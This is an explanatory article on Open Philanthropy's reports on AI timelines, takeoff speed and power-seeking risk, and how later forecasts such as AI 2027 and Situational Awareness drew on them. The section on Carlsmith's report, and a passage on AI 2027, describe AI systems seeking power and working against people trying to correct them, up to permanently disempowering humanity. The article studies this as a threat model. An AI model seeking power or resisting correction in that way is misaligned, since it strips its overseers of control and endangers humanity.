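# How Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines, takeoff and power-seeking influenced the AI forecasting debate

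## What the three reports calculated

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, how fast it will improve around that point, and how much harm it might do. Between 2020 and 2023, the Worldview Investigations team at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, published three long reports with numerical estimates for these questions. Ajeya Cotra estimated when people might develop transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

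Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) needed to judge how urgent AI risk was in order to allocate its money. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander put the funder's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had already argued in 2016 that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and the organisation began funding work on AI risk partly for that reason. It never adopted the reports as policy. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists all three and says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI.

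Cotra wrote most of her report between May 2019 and July 2020, from just after the release of the language model GPT-2 to just after that of GPT-3. She posted it to the forum LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to spread its graphics widely, since it might contain errors. Carlsmith's report followed in April 2021 and Davidson's in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT. An engineer on Davidson's project recalled that the basic model already existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

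### How much computation, and when someone can afford it

Cotra's method, usually known as bio anchors, is based on computation, which, unlike data and algorithms, has a standard unit, the FLOP (a single arithmetic operation). Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and in what year some project could pay for that many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a step-by-step account of the calculation in 2022.

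Nobody has direct data on the first question. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used the computation that went into "training" it as a guide to what a machine would need. "Training" a brain can be interpreted in several ways, and the resulting amounts of computation differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra called each interpretation an anchor.

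The lifetime anchor counts the computation that one brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra thought the raw figure was too low. It implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would already produce transformative AI, and human inventions are seldom as efficient as their natural counterparts. She adjusted the figure upwards and gave the anchor little weight. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

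Three more anchors use the brain only as a measure of processing power. They assume that a transformative model will perform about as many FLOP per "subjective second" as a brain does, where a subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person takes in during one second. Then:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length

Cotra estimated the number of data points from the model's size using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its data and its performance. The horizon length is how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This might be the length of a sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, or months for a skill that takes a person months to learn. Cotra regarded the horizon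 length as the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasting model and split the anchor into short, medium and long versions. The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing power and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
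| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that the real requirement is well above every anchor. If the anchors are stacked in order from least to most compute, the halfway point of the probability falls inside the medium-horizon anchor, a little above its median, which puts the combined median at about 10³⁵ FLOP. Raising the evolution figure a thousandfold would not change that median, but moving weight from medium to short horizons would lower it a good deal.

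For the second question, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. OpenAI's study *AI and Efficiency* had found a halving every 16 months on an image-recognition test, but Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers get quick feedback on such tests and would improve more slowly at something nobody had done. Later measurements cast doubt on this assumption.

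A rough calculation shows why the answer falls near the middle of the century. Together, the three trends multiply what the largest training run can achieve by about 2.5 each year. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one 40-billionth of 10³⁵. At that pace, the gap closes in 27 years. The calculation leaves out the burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the later cap on budgets, which would shift the result in opposite directions. The full model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its exact median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision.

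In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most machine-learning research, because that would speed up everything after it. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She also thought the coding work in machine-learning research could probably be learned by a smaller model trained with short horizons. The 2040 date is her personal judgement, not the result of a new run of the 2020 model.

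### When AI speeds up AI research

Bio anchors lets hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, however much AI itself could contribute by then. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over training requirements and replaced the steady rates with an economic model in which AI does a growing share of the research. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy (2023) builds on a quantity he calls effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. One FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten spent with those of 2020. For the largest training run,

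effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

so the growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of the whole.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the changes within a year if they made it a priority. The definition is based on what AI could do, and actual use might lag years behind. The end point corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, with the added condition that there are enough chips to run it in place of the people now doing the work.

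How long takeoff lasts depends on how much more effective compute is needed to get from the 20% system to AGI, and on how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The 10³⁶ figure is Cotra's median plus one order of magnitude, since AGI is a harder target than transformative AI. Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests two or fewer.

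For the speed he borrowed a standard equation from growth economics. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, the output of that research doubles *r* times. With *S* for the level of software, *R* for cumulative research input and *g* for a growth rate,

g(S) = r × g(R)

The full *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency on the image-recognition test had grown about 52% a year and research inputs about 20%, a ratio of roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra's discount for AGI, and varied it from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. The same method gave 5.2 for hardware.

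While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as funding and hiring allow. Once AI does it, *R* depends on *S*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Suppose the AI researchers take a year to double the total research effort to date. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but by then the workforce has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *r*. If *r* is 1.25, the workforce is 2.4 times as large and the next doubling takes about ten months. If *r* is 0.8, it takes nearly fourteen. When *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips until returns diminish or researchers run short of computation for experiments. Davidson put the chance of such a temporary "software-only singularity" at about 65%.

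The loop begins well before full automation. In a simplified version of the model, AI that automates half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half. It could raise output as much as eightfold, but the tasks that AI still cannot do limit the increase.

Davidson first estimated the length of takeoff from human investment alone, which adds about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. When he simulated human investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, the estimate rose to twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution cut it to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median year in which AI could readily automate all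 cognitive work was 2043.

The dates quoted for these models come from different calculations. The 2043 median comes from Davidson's random simulations, and he compared it with a bio anchors figure of 2053. His single run with best-guess inputs gives 2044, compared with 2050 for bio anchors. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson attributed about six years of the shift from Cotra's dates to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes moved the dates later.

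All of these dates depend on the training requirement that Davidson took from Cotra. When he reran the simulations with a median near 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved up to late 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. A reader who accepts the feedback loop but doubts the biological comparison could therefore get a forecast a decade earlier without changing any of Davidson's equations.

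### The chance of losing control

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether people would stay in charge of such systems, which neither model addressed. He did not use a simulation or a compute trend. He focused on AI systems that are better than the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system would have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Unlike a crashed plane or a melted reactor, it could also work against the people trying to repair the damage it caused.

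Carlsmith broke the danger into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
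| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the report's headline figure of about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would argue with the steps instead of the total. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also included an appendix on the hazards of multiplying probabilities through a long argument, but critics still objected to the multiplication.

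The first premise, on timelines, has only a small effect on this estimate. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the risk would rise to just under 8%. The third and fifth premises, each at 40%, lower the total far more, and they concern how hard it is to control such systems and whether people could correct a failure in time. Someone could therefore expect such systems much earlier than Cotra does and still share Carlsmith's view of the danger, or accept Cotra's date and reject Carlsmith's view.

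### Evidence of influence

Later writers could borrow a model's structure, a headline estimate, or the habit of measuring AI progress in training compute from these reports. The strongest evidence of borrowing is an author's statement that an equation, input or framework came from one of them. Davidson, for example, described his framework as an extension of Cotra's and drew his training requirements from her distribution.

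Citation is weaker evidence, because an author who cites the 2050 median has come across it but may have reached their own view on other grounds, or may cite it only to reject it.

A forecast can resemble the reports without having been influenced by them, because the reports drew on public sources. Cotra started from OpenAI's measurements of algorithmic progress, and Davidson took his growth equations from academic economics. A forecaster who counts FLOP or models research as a feedback loop could have used the same sources without reading either report.

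## What Kokotajlo, AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner took from the models

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later led the AI 2027 project, openly borrowed from Cotra. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) praised her model but disagreed with one input, the probability distribution over how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. He had drafted several documents of objections to her report. Some objections hardly changed the final date and others changed it a lot, so he wrote only about the one that mattered most.

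### A trillion times more compute

In the post, Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer became 10¹² times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. A project such as GPT-3, which actually used 10²³ FLOP, could then use 10³⁵. Kokotajlo sketched five things that AI developers might build by the end of 2020. One was a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games. Another was a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, whose copies would split large tasks into smaller ones and combine the results. The others were a simulation of evolution, an automated search through engineering designs, and a network of simulated neurons laid out according to brain scans. Cotra estimated that replaying evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more than would be available. Kokotajlo thought that designers could plausibly reduce the requirement by that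 factor, for instance by starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding them with food for solving puzzles.

He then asked how likely transformative AI would be to appear in this imaginary world. The answer corresponds to the share of Cotra's distribution at or below 10³⁵ FLOP, so anyone's estimate can be put directly into her model. Cotra said about 50%, because 10³⁵ was roughly her median. Kokotajlo said 90%, and added that he would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for unknowns and other people's judgement.

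To show how much the answer mattered, he worked through an answer of 80%. He kept the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10³⁵ but scaled it up to hold 80% of the probability instead of 50%. This multiplies every probability below that point by 1.6, so an amount of compute that Cotra thought 30% likely to be enough becomes 48% likely. The new median is therefore close to her old 30th percentile, which moves the date from about 2050 to about 2040.

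The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted the brain simulation. He calculated that the same procedure would cost about $3 for a *C. elegans* worm, which has only 302 neurons, yet he had not heard of anyone making it work. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people are, but he also rated this project the least likely of the five to succeed. Shah's broader objection was Cotra's own reasoning that engineers seldom design anything much better than evolution did, and that reproducing what evolution made could well take more than 12 orders of magnitude. After talking to other sceptics, Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that scaling laws would level off early, which would probably make the language-model project fail.

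He took some of Cotra's estimates as well as her framework. In the same discussion, he said he mostly deferred to her on how fast computation would get cheaper and spending would rise, though he thought trillion-dollar spending might come by 2030, decades earlier than she expected.

In a later exchange about Open Philanthropy's record, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of around 2030. One critic answered that his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and that it was strange to credit her. Another objection was that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to do this, but he thought playing with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he found it hard to attribute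 the change exactly.

The 2021 post is fairly good evidence against the first critic's objection, because it shows that Kokotajlo was using Cotra's model at the time and arguing about a single input. The second objection is harder to settle, because his memory is the only evidence of whether the spreadsheet changed his mind.

### How AI 2027 got its dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story in which an American company automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They published several technical forecasts with it, and many readers assumed that the story was derived from them. Kokotajlo gave a more complicated history after comparing memories with Lifland.

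The AI 2027 team used a simplified version of Davidson's model for the takeoff in a practice scenario, which it then scrapped. In the published scenario, the team initially put AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time. He had based that forecast on arguments about what AI would gain from more training as an agent and on a crude early version of one of the project's timeline models. Further modelling and new evidence then moved his median to 2028. The team kept 2027, which he still considered the single most likely year, because changing the date would have taken a lot of work without changing the scenario's implications.

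AI 2027 used its compute forecast directly in its story. The team worked on their own takeoff model until the last minute and used it mostly as a sanity check, though it also helped them choose the milestones in the plot. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the timelines forecast to a rough estimate in the middle of a blog post. Kokotajlo thought this comparison undersold the forecast, but agreed that the team had not simply run the models and written up the results.

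Davidson's influence is therefore clearest in an unpublished draft. Kokotajlo also named the website for Davidson's model as an example of the work that had shaped the team's views in early 2024. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which presents the published takeoff model, does not use Davidson's percentages of automated tasks. It sets out four milestones, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI, and then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

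| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of AI research | Human-only time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5× | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250× | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000× | |

Research that would take humans four years takes about four months, as the speed-up climbs from 5-fold to 25-fold. The whole sequence takes about a year. Davidson's median of 2.9 years covers a different period, starting when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

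The forecast holds training compute fixed, so all the progress comes from software, as in Davidson's "software-only singularity". It also uses his feedback loop and has a parameter called *r* with the same tipping point at 1. Davidson estimated *r* from measured efficiency gains, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred their value from their guess about the first gap in the table.

The AIs in AI 2027 seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, which is also Carlsmith's argument. The similarity is not evidence that the story drew on his report, since Kokotajlo traced this part of the plot to the project's own forecast of AI goals, and the idea is older than the report.

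### Time horizons in place of the brain

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced these forecasts with the AI Futures Model. The group said its model followed a line of work from the roboticist Hans Moravec through Cotra to Davidson in tracking the growth of training compute. The model still measured progress in effective compute and still assumed that AI would do a growing share of AI research. It no longer used the brain to estimate how much compute is enough, because the group thought that by 2025 AI's performance on tests provided better evidence.

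The main test comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same speed.

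Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's report introduced concepts like "time horizons" that are now in common use. METR acknowledges Cotra as a predecessor, but not as the source of its time-horizon measure. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing to describe AI's abilities by human working time. They add that Cotra's report discussed a similar concept, as did Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power (a different work from his report on power-seeking). In a footnote to its announcement of the results, METR also compares the measure to Ngo's idea and names Cotra's report as earlier work. Cotra and Karnofsky gave feedback on drafts.

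Cotra's horizon length also concerns how soon a model gets feedback during training, while METR's describes what a finished model can do. A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon in Cotra's sense can be very short even if it can later finish a task that takes a person hours. Alexander conflates the two when he argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon.

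The AI Futures Model uses METR's trend in place of Cotra's anchors. It assumes a time horizon at which AI could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then extrapolates how time horizons grow with effective compute to estimate how much effective compute that milestone would require, and simulates how soon a project would reach that amount, given its chips, human researchers and help from AI. After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

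The new starting point is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The forecast depends just as much on the shape of the trend. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the group expects each doubling to come more easily than the last. Assuming steady doubling instead moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Steady doubling at the faster pace of recent models, about every four months, gave 2030. METR (2026) warned that the model is "highly sensitive" to this assumption and that there is little data on it. Cotra's model had also depended heavily on one uncertain estimate, the compute requirement that Kokotajlo disputed in 2021.

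With Kokotajlo's inputs, the December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) in 2029, and he added a year based on his own judgement. With Lifland's inputs it predicted late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032. The model's dates were three to five years later than the AI 2027 forecasts. About two years of the longest delay came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the earlier version had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to software research. Another year came from accounting for the computation that experiments use. Davidson's model had included both constraints, so the new model moved back towards his in this respect.

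The group's update for the second quarter of 2026 added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. All three methods gave him nearly the same answer. The group also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027. A third forecaster was more cautious and gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

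In the same update, the group replaced effective compute with an index of benchmark results as the measure shown by default on the model's website, partly because treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seemed "increasingly fraught". The model still calculates the index from effective compute, the unit Cotra and Davidson used.

Epoch AI's model stayed closer to Davidson's. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of how AI and the economy affect each other. Investment buys chips and research, these raise effective compute, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *GATE* credits Davidson with inspiring its treatment of automation and takes from him the "FLOP gap", the distance between the compute at which AI begins to have a significant economic effect and the compute at which it can do everything.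 Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to the share of tasks that AI can do. With Davidson's best-guess figures of 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, for example, a system trained on 10³⁴ would be halfway across the gap.

*GATE* also cites Cotra, alongside a 1976 paper by Moravec, for the idea that compute determines what AI can do. It mainly adds an economic model, in which an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE*'s median settings put AGI in 2034. *GATE* thanks Kokotajlo for his comments, and METR's paper thanks Cotra, so the people building these models were reading one another's drafts.

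### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Aschenbrenner likened the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then asked when effective compute would grow by the same amount again, rather than estimating how much compute such AI would require, as Cotra had.

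Aschenbrenner divided AI progress into three parts. Training compute for the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had added another half an order of magnitude a year. He called the third part "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step, or giving it tools. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote workers, but did not include it in his graph of effective compute.

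If compute and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, the total over four years is four orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's headline figure was 100,000-fold. He thought a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 was very likely by the end of 2027 and a thousandfold increase plausible, and his best guess for algorithms was another hundredfold. His estimates therefore reach the headline figure if compute grows a thousandfold.

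Aschenbrenner took these growth rates from Epoch AI, which he credits, and from a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of progress in image recognition. Cotra had started from an older study of the same kind of task but assumed slower progress than it found. At half an order of magnitude a year, the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven months, compared with the two to three years she assumed. Aschenbrenner and Cotra used the same unit and the same kind of evidence, but anyone who read Epoch or OpenAI could have found both, so the similarity does not show that he got them from her.

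The next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is closer to Davidson. Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If a million times more research effort made algorithms improve only ten times faster, they would gain five orders of magnitude in one year instead of ten years. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar median of about six orders of magnitude for the first year after full automation.

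Aschenbrenner then considered why this might not happen. Researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, which he thought was the most important bottleneck. Any tasks that AI could not yet do would hold back the rest, which might delay the acceleration by a couple of years. Ideas might also get harder to find, but he read the evidence as showing that the feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson had considered the same obstacles and reached a similar conclusion about *r*, with more uncertainty. Aschenbrenner also argued that AI need only automate AI research to start the process. Cotra had given the same argument as her main reason for shortening her timelines in 2022.

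Aschenbrenner wrote that "thorough economic modeling work" supported his basic story, but did not name a model in that sentence. He may have meant Davidson's, but academic work on research and growth would also fit the description. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on a draft of Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He therefore probably knew the arguments in this circle, but thanking two people for discussions does not show that he drew on a particular report. The borrowing he documents in detail is from Epoch.

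Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up well. Alexander quotes Epoch figures of 3.6 times a year for compute and 3.0 for algorithms (0.56 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year). The match is less impressive because Aschenbrenner had used Epoch's earlier estimates of the same trends. At the combined rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute would grow about 13,000-fold in four years and roughly 80,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. His figure of 100,000 is about right for the longer period but too high for the four years he gave.

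## Whether the reports' estimates held expectations back

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner came to expect AGI far sooner than Cotra did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes Open Philanthropy made such views harder to hold by putting its money and reputation behind a median forecast of 2050 and a 5% risk of catastrophe.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's essay on Cotra's report, first attacks the report's method. It opens with an imaginary conversation set in 1988, in which Hans Moravec has just projected human-level AI for about 2010 and a fictional Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could know the date. Yudkowsky himself thought people could be confident that AGI would come eventually without being able to date it. Brains and computers work by different mechanisms, so he saw no reason to think that the number of operations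 in a brain, or in the whole of evolution, could be used to estimate how many a machine would need. He also expected new methods to make such estimates irrelevant. If deep learning was not going to pay off until the 2050s, he thought the many people looking for something better would probably find it first.

In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He valued her framework for setting bounds on when AI would arrive rather than for predicting an exact date. On this view, a better method of building AI would make it arrive before the model's date, but the model would still be useful. However, Cotra also gave 2050 as her own median, so readers were right to take it as a forecast.

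In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly that view. He asked for evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had promoted their views. He would not count internal debate, or conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which he compared to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week.

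He accused Carlsmith, in one sentence, of a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's term for making an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1, so the product shrinks with each step they add. Six steps at 80% each give only 26%. People also tend to forget how much more likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened.

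Carlsmith estimated each probability assuming the earlier premises were true, so the structure alone does not make his total wrong. The disagreement is about whether he raised the later probabilities enough to reflect this. Someone who put 80% instead of 40% on both the third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build) and the fifth (that people fail to contain the damage) would get a total of about 21% instead of 5%.

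### What Open Philanthropy did with the dates

Few of the replies disputed Yudkowsky's account of what Open Philanthropy had believed. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's views in 2020. Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, gave figures consistent with Yudkowsky's account. In 2021 he had put at least 10% on transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, and he had held similar views for several years. His median was a decade later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that dissenters in the leadership mostly favoured longer timelines. By the 2025 discussion, he put more than 50% on transformative AI by about 2031.

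Karnofsky accepted that his timelines might count as bad, though he knew of very few people who had made equally specific and more accurate forecasts. He denied that his timelines had led to bad decisions. He argued that a 10% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work, and he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared this to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full probability distribution for its future price. He also thought that some people with very short timelines would have spent the money worse. Many of them wanted more technical alignment research and less policy work, and some seemed to treat the amount given away as a measure of success.

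Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the figures Yudkowsky quoted. By his account, many staff expected such scenarios, and many thought a funder could influence them most easily. He admitted he had documented only part of this. His main evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% figure affected how highly the organisation ranked AI risk.

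Yudkowsky also complained that a funder that thinks AI is probably distant and survivable ends up paying for papers that do more harm than good, because it selects researchers who suit it and the others know what it wants to hear. The former Berkeley researcher remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to reveal a belief in case grantees adopted it. The same researcher thought some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money. Another commenter said Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. That suggests Open Philanthropy was wary of being associated with MIRI, but it doesn't show that anyone's date for AGI affected the grant. Nobody counted the projects that went unfunded or the researchers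 who softened their conclusions, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

The better evidence for Yudkowsky is that some people seem to have kept their shorter timelines private. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly. They feared others would decide that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. In the EA Forum discussion of the same post, the philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report estimated. If both are right, the organisation's best-known forecast put AI later than many of its associates privately expected, and outsiders who deferred to it got a misleading picture.

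The charge fits Oxford less well, although Yudkowsky included "Oxford EA" (the effective altruists based there) in it. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot their probability of AGI over time. He reported eight median dates, ranging from 2024 to 2079. Five fell between 2032 and 2035, and the median of all eight was 2034.

Open Philanthropy's staff also revised their dates before ChatGPT. Cotra published her 2040 median in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. The engineer who dated Davidson's basic model to December 2021 also said the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. So its shorter dates were not a reaction to the chatbot, but the public could not read them until early 2023.

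### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's date could be too late even if her method was sound. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten discussed an audit by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with algorithmic progress, was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Physical compute alone was growing 3.6-fold a year. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they had left out the increasing length of training runs. Their larger error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which was threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

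The expected rate of 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 or so that follows from Cotra's long-run trends, probably because it includes the burst of spending she foresaw before 2025.

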